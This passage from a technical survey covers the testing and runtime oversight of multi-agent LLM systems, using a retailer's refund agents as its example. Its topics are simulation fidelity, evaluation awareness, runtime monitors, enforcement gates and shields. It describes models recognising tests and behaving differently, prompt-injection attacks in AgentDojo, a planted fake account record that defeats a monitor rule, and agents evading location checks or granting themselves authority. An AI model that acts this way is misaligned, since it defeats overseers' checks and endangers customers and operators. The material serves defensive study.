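Tools are harder to reproduce because their responses depend on files and services that keep changing. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team had another language model simulate the tools, then asked a second model to tell the real run from the simulated one. When the simulator had only the conversation, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to live services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

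Deployment simulation tests one model's next reply to a fixed history, not interacting agents. The retailer could use it to find out whether a new model would escalate 4% or 6% of past claims, a valuable input for the queue simulation. The spiral of resubmissions would not appear, because the new replies never lengthen the queue or reach another agent. Williams and colleagues point out that the method, like any plain sampling, is also likely to miss very rare failures.

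### Simulated customers

Recorded conversations can't show how a customer would respond to an agent's new replies, so many tests use a language model to play the customer. Two studies had people play the customer instead on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users were easier for the agent to serve, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and rarely push back when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's. On an index of resemblance to human users,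 the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

Simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it is with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks so that an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. Its average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated users, its success rate with people was 30.8%, while on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% it was 39.0%. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may be chance, since only five simulated runs per task determined which tasks counted as hard.

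The match also varied with the customers' race and dialect. Success averaged 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A retailer that tests only with simulated customers could overlook a fault that affects some customers far more than others.

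Small errors of this kind can have a large effect on a queue. If real customers describe their problems less clearly than simulated ones, the agents might escalate 14% of claims in a surge instead of the simulated 12%. The reviewers would then receive 168 cases an hour and decide 120, so the queue would reach 40 cases in 50 minutes instead of 100 minutes.

Automatic grading adds further errors. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, but people in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that losses of validity multiply across tasks, simulated users and grading. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what a test should measure, only 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and errors can also cancel out, as some did in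 OpenAI's forecasts. He has a stronger case when he warns that graders who all see the same distorted conversation can agree perfectly and still be wrong about real customers.

Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. Better prompts may not remove the need for this check. When the researchers told a model to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

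### Models that recognise a test

A simulation with perfectly realistic customers could still mislead if the agents noticed that it was a simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may act more carefully because someone is watching, or more recklessly because nothing is at stake.

Models can now often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. The study tested whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether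 they think about it unprompted or act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews other work that links such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment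 of a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

Realistic inputs reduce the problem. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. For simulated deployments, which begin with real conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The retailer can likewise test its agents on recorded claims instead of invented ones from "Test Customer 1". It can also mix simulated and real transcripts and ask the model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds, the retailer should find out how it recognized the simulation before trusting a pass on R1.

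### Multiplying by a safety factor

Given all these possible errors, an operator might assume that the real failure rate is higher than the simulated one. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate $p$ by a safety factor $n$. This factor should be larger for complex systems and smaller for constrained ones with well-tested simulations, but they leave the value of $n$ to the operator's judgement.

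If the retailer multiplies its simulated rate of 0.2% by a factor of 5, it gets an estimated real rate of 1%, which just meets R3. If the simulation were wrong by as much as OpenAI's worst forecast, a factor of 21, the real rate would be 4.2%, or about 46 bad shifts a year instead of the 11 that R3 allows.

A factor of 5 would have covered 19 of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. The exception was calculator hacking, and the next-worst underestimate was 3.5-fold. A factor of 21 would have covered all 20, but the retailer would then have to show that the simulated rate is below 0.048%. That takes about 6,300 runs without a failure, compared with about 1,500 for a factor of 5. OpenAI's forecasts concern single replies, however, and nobody has published a comparable list for interacting agents.

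A factor also cannot account for failures that the simulation cannot produce. The smart-home simulator passed all 240 trials, and no factor can scale a failure rate of zero to 17.5%. If the retailer's simulator omits the resubmission rule, it won't produce the runaway queue either.

Near a tipping point, it makes more sense to add the margin to the load, as engineers do when they design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry. The retailer's records show a 12% escalation rate, but it could require the queue to stay short in a surge with a 14% rate. Such a surge would bring 168 cases an hour, which is exactly what 14 reviewers can decide at 12 each, so the retailer would need a fifteenth to have spare capacity. This margin protects against errors in the escalation rate and the reviewers' speed, whatever their cause, but not against a payment service that updates its totals too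 late.

### Releasing in stages

Since no calculation can rule out such surprises, the operator should meet them while they can do little damage. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences: simulation, an isolated sandbox, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. If a stage contradicts the one before it, the operator investigates before going further. For the refund agents, the stages could look like this:

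| Stage | What runs | Evidence needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Mostly stand-ins, with some shifts using the deployed agents | R3 holds for every plausible reviewer speed and in a 14% surge |
| Sandbox | All 200 deployed agents, recorded claims, an imitation payment service | Escalation rates match the simulation; no violation of R1 or R2, even with timeouts and delayed totals |
| Pilot | 20 agents with real customers and real money | A month of shifts within the predicted ranges, some of them with no extra staff |
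| Full use | All 200 agents, added in steps | At each step, queues and refunds stay within bounds before more agents join |

Abeywickrama and colleagues add two useful precautions from work on robot swarms. Before deployment, engineers list the gaps they expect between testing and reality, and the changes in behaviour they may cause. The retailer's list might include customers who write in other languages and the unknown share of copies that reviewers recognise. Engineers then run the first tests in real conditions somewhere harmless, such as a storage area away from emergency routes, and operators must be able to shut down the whole swarm at once.

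A month-long pilot has 90 shifts. If 4.2% of shifts were bad, the pilot would have only a 2% chance of containing none, so it would almost certainly expose an error as large as OpenAI's worst. It can't confirm R3, because even after 90 good shifts the retailer could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.3%. The pilot may also miss the conditions that matter most. If a faulty batch arrives in one shift out of 200, the pilot has a 64% chance of containing none. If none arrives, the retailer should abstain on how the system handles surges, or test it with a drill, instead of recording a pass.

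Extra human attention can make a pilot look better than the full system will be. Reid and colleagues warn that closer oversight may hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back. Suppose all 10 reviewers oversee the 20 pilot agents. The agents handle 120 claims an hour and the reviewers can decide just as many, so they could keep up even if the agents escalated everything. No surge could start a runaway queue, and the resubmission timer would appear harmless.

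Cutting the reviewers in proportion creates a different distortion. One reviewer for 20 agents has the same average load as 10 for 200, but a single busy spell is enough to cause a wait. In the standard queueing model, 40% of the pilot's cases would queue, compared with 0.9% in the full system, and almost 4% would wait longer than 20 minutes and trigger a resubmission. The retailer should therefore simulate the pilot with its actual number of agents and reviewers, and compare the pilot's results with that forecast instead of the full system's. It should also log every time someone steps in to fix a problem, and count it as a failure if nobody would be there to fix it after the pilot.

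Full use brings conditions that the pilot could not include, such as a faulty product that reaches all 200 agents at once. Adding agents in steps, say from 20 to 60 to 120, gives the retailer a chance to notice if waits are growing faster than the number of agents. Showing that R3 holds still takes 299 clean shifts, or 100 days, and a new model or prompt during that time may force the retailer to restart the count.

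## Checking behaviour while the system runs

Even a careful staged release can miss faults, so the retailer also needs a monitor to check the trace as events arrive. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which explores every possible run of a model in advance. A monitor checks only the current run and needs no model of the system, so it also works for agents whose internal workings the operator can't inspect, such as a rented language model.

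### From a formula to a monitor

An event is one record in the trace, such as a payment or an approval. The formulas of linear temporal logic describe runs that never end, but a monitor only has the events so far, a finite trace $u$. Its verdict on a formula $\varphi$ depends on all the ways in which the run could continue:

$$\text{verdict}(u,\varphi)=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

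"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because no later event can change them. "Undecided" means that the run could still go either way.

A program can't examine infinitely many continuations one by one, but it can rewrite the formula after each event to describe what the rest of the run must do. This technique is called formula progression. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that formula progression produces exactly the verdicts above, as long as the program recognises when a rewritten formula has become always true or always false.

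R1 forbids refunds above \$500 before a reviewer approves them. For one claim, its formula is $(\neg p\ \mathbf{U}\ a)\lor\mathbf{G}\,\neg p$, where $p$ means that a payment takes the claim over \$500 and $a$ means that a reviewer approves it. If an event is neither $p$ nor $a$, the formula rewrites to itself. An approval turns it into "true", and a payment over the limit turns it into "false". Since only three formulas can ever appear, the monitor is an automaton with three states:

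| Current state | Reviewer approves | Payment takes the claim over \$500 | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (start) | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| Satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

Suppose an agent splits a \$900 refund into two payments and the approval comes too late:

| Event | Total paid on the claim | Verdict on R1 |
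|---|---|---|
| Agent pays \$450 | \$450 | undecided |
| Agent escalates the claim | \$450 | undecided |
| Agent pays another \$450 | \$900 | violated |
| Reviewer approves the claim | \$900 | violated |

The retailer runs one copy of the automaton for each claim, along with a running total that shows when a payment crosses the limit. Most copies never reach a verdict. For example, a \$40 refund needs no approval and doesn't cross the limit, so its copy still has no verdict when the retailer closes the claim and deletes the copy.

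The automaton also reveals a gap in R1. Once a reviewer has approved a claim, the verdict is permanently "satisfied", so an agent with approval for a \$600 refund could pay \$6,000 without violating R1. The retailer can fix this by requiring each approval to specify an amount and redefining $p$ as a payment above both \$500 and the approved amount. The monitor must then check every payment, including those after an approval.

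### Why an answer needs a deadline

The retailer might also want every claim to get an answer eventually, written $\mathbf{G}(\text{claimed}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{answered})$. As with $\mathbf{F}\,\text{answered}$, no finite trace can refute this formula. No finite trace can confirm it either, because a later claim could go unanswered, so the verdict always stays "undecided". Amjad and colleagues use the same pattern of requests and replies to illustrate a property for which no monitor is useful.

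With a 60-minute deadline, the formula becomes $\mathbf{G}(\text{claimed}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{answered})$, and any claim left unanswered for more than an hour violates it. The monitor still can't report "satisfied" while the system is running, since a later claim might miss the deadline.

The monitor also needs a clock. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) points out that a verdict can depend on how much time has passed since the last event. If the refund system crashes and stops sending records, a monitor that runs only when a record arrives will never detect the missed deadlines. A clock signal to the monitor once a minute is enough to prevent this.

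### One monitor or several

No monitor that reads a single agent's log can check R2, the daily limit of \$1,000 per customer. The retailer could send every payment record to one central monitor, or give each agent its own monitor and have the monitors exchange records. It could also split the customers among several monitors. The agents handle 1,200 claims an hour, and with at most one payment per claim the designs compare as follows:

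| Design | Messages an hour | Delay before a total is complete | Effect if one monitor crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | up to 1,200 | one message | nobody checks R2 |
| 200 monitors that send each record to all the others | up to 238,800 | one message | every total may miss one agent's payments |
| 10 monitors, each for a tenth of the customers | up to 1,200 | one message | nobody checks R2 for a tenth of the customers |

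Splitting the customers works well because one customer's total doesn't depend on another's. Some properties can't be split this way. Suppose separate monitors watch the review queue, the payment service and the model server, and the retailer wants to know whether the queue is ever over 40 while the payment service is down and the model server is overloaded. The queue's monitor can't assume the other two conditions are false just because they don't appear in its own log. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011), each monitor rewrites the formula using what it has observed and passes the unresolved part to another monitor. This avoids sending every event to every monitor, but passing the formula along delays the verdict.

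*Concurrency-Preserving and Sound Monitoring of Multi-Threaded Component-Based Systems* (2016) notes that early methods of this kind also required all components to process events in step with each other. That requirement would not suit the refund agents, because they act whenever they are ready and messages about their actions can arrive in different orders.

In the earlier case, a customer has received \$600 when two agents, A and B, each pay another \$400 at the same moment. If each agent has its own monitor, both monitors first calculate a total of \$1,000 and report no violation, although the retailer has already paid \$1,400. Each monitor then receives the other's record, adds \$400 and reports that R2 has failed. Both reach the same total, but A's monitor records B's payment as the one that broke the limit and B's monitor records A's, because each counted the other agent's payment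 last. The monitors can therefore detect the violation without a common order of payments, but they would need one to prevent it.

Order does matter for R1, and timestamps from two machines may not show whether the approval or the payment came first. The method in *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (2017) keeps a separate rewritten formula for every order of events that fits the reports. One order satisfies R1 and the other violates it, so the monitor can't give a verdict unless the log also links the payment to its approval. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of events, reaching 120 for five events in unknown order.

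### How well existing monitors work

Older platforms for hand-written agents use a fixed message format, which makes messages easy to check. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for one such platform, JaCaMo. A "sniffer" copies every message between agents, and another component forwards the copies to an external program that checks them. If the program finds a violation, a monitor agent inside the system is notified and can warn the agents involved. The other agents need no code for detecting violations.

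The team demonstrated the design on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. When a user asks a chatbot to check a bed plan, an assistant agent, an optimiser and a validator exchange messages. One rule the monitor checks is that the user must not change the subject before the result arrives. The demonstration shows that the design works in one case, but not how many faults the monitor would catch.

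There is better evidence on detection rates for language-model agents. Many of their rules refer to a particular claim, customer or payee, so they need a logic with variables. In metric first-order temporal logic, one formula can state R1 for all claims:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall c\,\bigl(\text{over limit}(c)\rightarrow\text{once approved}(c)\bigr),$$

where "once" means at some earlier time. MonPoly is an established monitor for this logic. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used it to check recorded runs from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

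The monitor MonPoly checked runs against five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". It flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. Three other monitors flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so the misses probably come from the rules and recordings, not from MonPoly. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo, the share flagged ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% for successful attacks and from 16.7% to 34.8% for harmless runs. In about half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, MonPoly reported a violation before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier.

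The false alarms are largely due to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no run contains an approval, and a rule that requires approval before payment flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. A list of forbidden words in tool names would have performed as well. Approvals are much more common when a customer can reply. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

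Rules can be more specific when the trace holds more history. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag only payees who had never appeared in the account records, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. But an attacker could defeat the new rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which worked in 94% of the flagged runs. The attack stopped working once the rule accepted only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. This attack is another reason for the refund monitor to take approvals only from the reviewers' own system.

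Some systems combine monitors that check different things. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which sends events to several monitors and gives each one only the fields it needs. In a scripted test with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, a monitor of approvals and timing missed two unsafe calls, and a monitor of report contents missed a different two. Together they caught all six and raised no false alarms.

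Leaving a field out of the events can make correct monitoring impossible. When Ferrando removed the incident number, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. If two histories require different verdicts but give the monitor identical input, it must get at least one wrong. Dropping whole events can also distort timing. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, a monitor that discards some of the events after an approval will accept approvals that are too old.

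The monitors usually take far less time to run than a call to a language model. In Ferrando's benchmark, a tool call under AgenticRV took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, although these monitors did no real checking. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did check its rules, and it took about 5 microseconds per event on average. The system was built for simulated military tasks such as medical evacuation, and combines rules about places, timing and the content of text.

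In 400 randomly varied evacuation scenarios, the combined monitor missed no attacks and flagged no harmless runs, with 95% upper bounds of 1.8% on the miss rate and 2.0% on the false-alarm rate. The best pair of rule types missed 27.7% of attacks. The monitor would probably do worse in the field, because the researchers designed the attacks to test their own rules. When they attacked the monitoring itself, they found three tools that could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record. The retailer would have a similar problem if its agents could issue store credit through a tool that doesn't log a payment, because R1 and R2 would both appear to hold.

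Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty grade, mostly because only one or two studies support each.

### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far report a violation when it happens, or at best when an agent attempts the action. A predictive monitor estimates how likely a violation is in the near future. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines it as a program that takes the history to date and calculates the probability that a given pattern appears now or within the next $k$ steps.

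*ProbGuard* (2025) learns these probabilities from old traces. It sorts the situations in the traces into a limited number of states and counts how often each state follows another. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent runs, ProbGuard identifies the current state, calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and raises an alert or intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. The tests covered self-driving cars and agents that act in physical surroundings.

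The retailer could build a simple version for the review queue. Suppose its traces show that when the queue is between 20 and 40 cases, it passes 40 within the next five minutes 10% of the time, falls below 20 in 30% of cases and otherwise stays in the same range. If a queue that falls below 20 is very unlikely to grow back at once, the probability of passing 40 within 15 minutes is

$$0.1+0.6\times 0.1+0.6^2\times 0.1=0.196.$$

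The queue therefore has about an 80% chance of staying within its limit, and a monitor with a 90% threshold would raise an alert.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the choice of states. A queue of 38 cases in a surge will pass 40 within five minutes, and a queue of 21 on an ordinary day will almost certainly shrink, yet the model gives both the same 19.6%. Adding the recent escalation rate to the state would separate them. The retailer may also have too little data, because queues seldom reach 20 on ordinary shifts. It can add data from simulated surges, but any errors in the simulation would then affect the monitor's estimates.

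*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes using a language model to predict how a run might continue and a conventional monitor to check those predictions. For example, a model that has learned from driving logs might predict that a car will brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. A bad prediction could cause a needless warning but wouldn't change the verdict on events that have already happened.

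### Checking the assumptions behind a simulation

A monitor can also check whether the conditions assumed in an earlier simulation or proof still hold. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) does this for a car's cruise control. It uses model checking to prove that once the car believes it is safe to accelerate, at every later point it will eventually believe so again or brake. With no assumptions about the driver, the proof took 30 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe reduced this to about 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

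The researchers generated the run-time monitor and the model for the proof from the same description of the driver, so both used the same assumptions. They then changed the program so that the driver could override the car. The proof still held, but only under the shared assumptions. In a driving simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error as soon as the driver did so, indicating that the proof no longer applied. An error doesn't always mean danger, since a driver might press both pedals without causing a crash.

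The retailer's simulations make several assumptions that it can monitor in the same way: escalation rates stay at or below 14%, each reviewer decides 12 cases an hour, no agent resubmits a case within 20 minutes, and the payment service updates a customer's total before the next payment. The last assumption needs a separate check because the queue would look normal even if the totals were late.

Monitoring the escalation rate could give an early warning of a surge. The agents handle 200 claims every ten minutes and normally escalate about 8 of them. In a surge with a 12% escalation rate, they escalate about 24. If the monitor raises an alert at 20 or more, it has more than an 80% chance of detecting the surge in its first full ten minutes, about an hour and a half before the queue reaches 40. If escalations are independent on ordinary days, it will raise a false alert roughly once a month.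 Slow changes need other tests, because a gradual rise from 4% to 6% would rarely trigger this one.

### When most alarms are false

Some violations leave no clear mark in the trace. An agent might approve a fraudulent claim that looks much like an honest one, and the retailer would need a statistical detector to find it. Suppose a shift has 9,600 claims and two of them are true violations. The detector flags 99% of violations and 1% of legitimate claims. It then raises about 96 false alarms and 2 true ones, so the probability that a flagged claim is a violation is only

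$$\frac{2\times 0.99}{2\times 0.99+9{,}598\times 0.01}\approx 2\%.$$

If reviewers check every alarm, they get about 12 extra cases an hour, which is an hour's work for one reviewer. On an ordinary day, this raises their load from 48 cases an hour to 60, well below the 120 they can decide. In a 12% surge, it raises arrivals from 144 cases an hour to 156, so the queue grows by 36 cases an hour instead of 24 and reaches 40 after 67 minutes instead of 100. The detector would therefore bring on the runaway queue about half an hour sooner. Reviewers who find that 49 out of 50 alarms are false may also stop reading them carefully.

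Better detection of violations wouldn't help much, because the detector already misses almost none. To make half of the alarms true, the retailer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.02%. The retailer could also run a different check on the 98 flagged claims. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about one false alarm would be left. But a check built on the same language model would probably repeat many of the original mistakes.

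The general rules tested by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues would be unworkable here. They flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. If they flagged the same share of refund claims, the reviewers would receive about 350 alarms an hour, nearly three times what they can handle. The researchers recommend such rules for sorting cases for review, not for blocking actions. The specific checks for R1 and R2 raise no false alarms when the records are complete and correct.

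### What no monitor can settle

Deadlines solve the problem of claims that never get a verdict, but other properties still have it. For example, no finite trace can settle whether "the queue eventually stays below 40 for good". Bollig describes an algorithm that an operator can use before deploying a monitor to check whether a verdict always remains possible for a given system and formula. Even then, the verdict may take too long to be useful, so *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) also considers the stricter requirement that a verdict be possible within a fixed number of further events.

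For some expressive logics that can state time limits, no algorithm can compute the exact verdict for every formula and trace. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) instead uses monitors that never give a wrong verdict but may stay undecided even when the trace already determines the verdict. This limitation doesn't affect the 60-minute deadline, which needs only a timer for each open claim.

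Hidden state also limits what a run-time check can detect. In one of Bollig's examples, a system produces the same visible events whether or not an internal fault has occurred, so no observer can detect the fault. In another, a visible sign always follows the fault, but it can take arbitrarily long to appear. If a refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's photo and the log records only a normal \$400 payment, more analysis of that log won't reveal the problem. The retailer has to record more, such as the photo.

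Some properties, called hyperproperties, relate several traces to each other. For example, the retailer may require that two customers with the same claim get the same decision even if they write in different dialects. A single trace can't violate this requirement, so the monitor has to store traces and compare them. It can prove a violation by finding two matching claims with different decisions, but it can't prove that no such pair will ever occur. Real claims are seldom identical, so the retailer can create its own pairs by changing only the dialect of a recorded claim. It can then give both versions to an agent in the sandbox, several times each, because the agent's decisions vary at random.

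The retailer might also ask what its agents could do together, such as whether two agents that see only their own claims have a joint strategy for exceeding the daily limit. If each agent has partial information and remembers everything it has observed, this kind of question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system, even among systems with finitely many states. The agents have to coordinate without knowing what the others have seen, and their growing private histories can encode the steps of any computer program. An algorithm that always found the answer could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Limiting each agent's memory to a fixed size makes the question decidable, but language-model agents have far too many possible strategies to search. A monitor for R2 does not have to answer this question, because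 it only adds up what the agents have already paid.

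## Blocking or replacing unsafe actions

A monitor that reads the payment log can report that an agent has paid \$900 without approval, but by then the customer has the money. Enforcement checks an action before it takes effect. The agent proposes a payment, a gate compares the proposal with the trace so far, and the payment service makes the payment only if the gate allows it.

For this to work, every payment, including store credit, must pass through the gate, and the agents must be unable to change the gate's records. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, points out that if all the events a policy concerns occur at one component, enforcing the policy there requires trusting only that component. For R1 and R2 that component is the payment service, so the agents don't have to be trusted.

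### What stopping an agent can guarantee

The bluntest gate ends an agent's run when the next action would break a rule. Schneider worked out which policies such a gate can enforce if it knows only the steps taken so far. The policy must judge each run on its own. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it, and every bad run must break it after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, then

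$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\tau:\;\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau\notin P,$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all possible continuations.

R1 and R2 are safety properties. "Every approved claim is eventually paid" is not one, because stopping an agent never makes it pay a claim. R3 isn't one either, because no single shift can violate it.

A gate that stops the agent also can't enforce some safety properties. "Every case gets a decision within 20 minutes" is a safety property because a run that misses the deadline has violated it permanently. The gate can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, because stopping the program stops the count.

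### Suppressing, delaying and substituting

Ending the run over one bad payment leaves the customer with no answer. A gate can respond in gentler ways:

| Response | In the refund example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the agent's run | The claim stays unfinished |
| Suppress | Drop the payment and tell the agent why | The agent may not find another way to finish |
| Delay | Hold the payment until the approval arrives | The approval may never come |
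| Substitute | Escalate the claim instead of paying it | The gate must be able to perform the replacement |

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) compares gates that stop a program, suppress its actions, insert new ones, or both suppress and insert. If the program might do anything at all and the gate must leave compliant runs untouched, every type can enforce only safety properties.

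The gentler gates can enforce more when something is known about the program in advance. Suppose every run ends with a stop signal. A gate that can insert actions can wait for the signal and then unlock any account the agent has left locked. This guarantees that every locked account is unlocked by the end of the run, which a gate that only suppresses actions can't do. The gate can still insert only actions it can take itself, so it can escalate a claim but can't supply a reviewer's approval.

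Bauer and colleagues also describe a gate for a market where customers take apples and pay for them. The gate holds back the action of taking apples until the payment arrives, then releases both together. Their example has a single customer and leaves out what others might do while the action is held back, which is the difficulty with R2.

Gates that only stop programs are easy to combine, and two of them together enforce both policies, but gates that edit actions can cause violations of each other's policies. For example, if one gate checks for forbidden store credit and a later gate replaces a blocked payment with store credit, the result violates the first gate's policy.

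### Shields

A gate that checks only the next action may detect a danger too late to avoid it. A shield is a gate that also checks whether the system can stay safe afterwards. For example, a warehouse robot might have $d$ free cells ahead of it and a speed $v$ of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it moves forward at the new speed. It must never run past the last free cell.

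1. List the relevant states, here all pairs $(d,v)$ with $d\ge 0$.
2. Remove every state from which all actions lead to a crash. These are $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, where even braking comes too late.
3. Remove every state from which all actions lead to a crash or to a state already removed, and repeat until nothing changes. This removes $(2,3)$, because braking from there leads to $(0,2)$.
4. While the robot runs, permit only actions that lead to one of the remaining states.

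With five free cells and a speed of 2, the robot is not allowed to accelerate. If it accelerated, it would move three cells and reach $(2,3)$ without hitting anything, but it would then crash within two steps whatever it did. Keeping its speed leads to $(3,2)$, which is safe.

In general, with $W_0$ as the set of states that are not yet violations, the shield computes

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \exists a\ \forall s'\in \mathrm{Next}(s,a),\ s'\in W_k\}$$

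until the set stops shrinking. $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ contains every state that action $a$ might lead to, so the result allows for bad luck as long as the model includes it. If the floor is wet and the model assumes it is dry, the guarantee is worthless.

### Switching to a trusted controller

A related design, the Simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The advanced controller runs the machine until the machine nears a limit, and then the simple one takes over. Engineers only have to prove that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from the point where it takes over.

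That point has to leave enough room to stop. If a robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and its simple controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs up to 2 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance twice a second, the robot can cover up to another metre between checks, so the simple controller must take over at 3 metres.

A refund agent can fall back on sending every claim to a human. This is safe for one agent, but 13 doing it at once are enough to overload the reviewers, and agents that share a model may well reach their limits together, much as Waymo's cars did during the power cut. A better fallback for the retailer would be a short program that pays small refunds to the original card and leaves the rest pending. Engineers have to test whichever fallback they choose with all the agents using it at once.

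### Shields for several agents

A joint shield treats all the agents as one system. The robot above has 100 states if it can see up to 24 free cells ahead, so two robots have 10,000 joint states and five have 10 billion. The actions multiply as well, from 3 for one robot to 243 combinations for five. Computing a joint shield this way is infeasible for 200 agents.

Separate shields avoid the state explosion, but each needs an assumption about the other agents. If robots follow each other down an aisle and none reverses, each can treat the position of the robot ahead as a wall. Five shields with 100 states each are then enough. Each shield also prevents its own robot from reversing, so the assumption holds until someone adds a robot without a shield.

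In early work on shielded multi-agent learning, around 2021, researchers trained agents in small simulated worlds with either one central shield or several shields that each covered part of the world. By 2025, researchers were building separate shields from explicit assumptions and guarantees.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the same split to language-model agents. Each contract states what an agent must do and what it may assume about its environment, including all other agents. The contracts' counters cover a single agent's session, so they could cap what one agent pays but would not by themselves enforce R2. Xiao and colleagues call the work a first step towards combining contracts.

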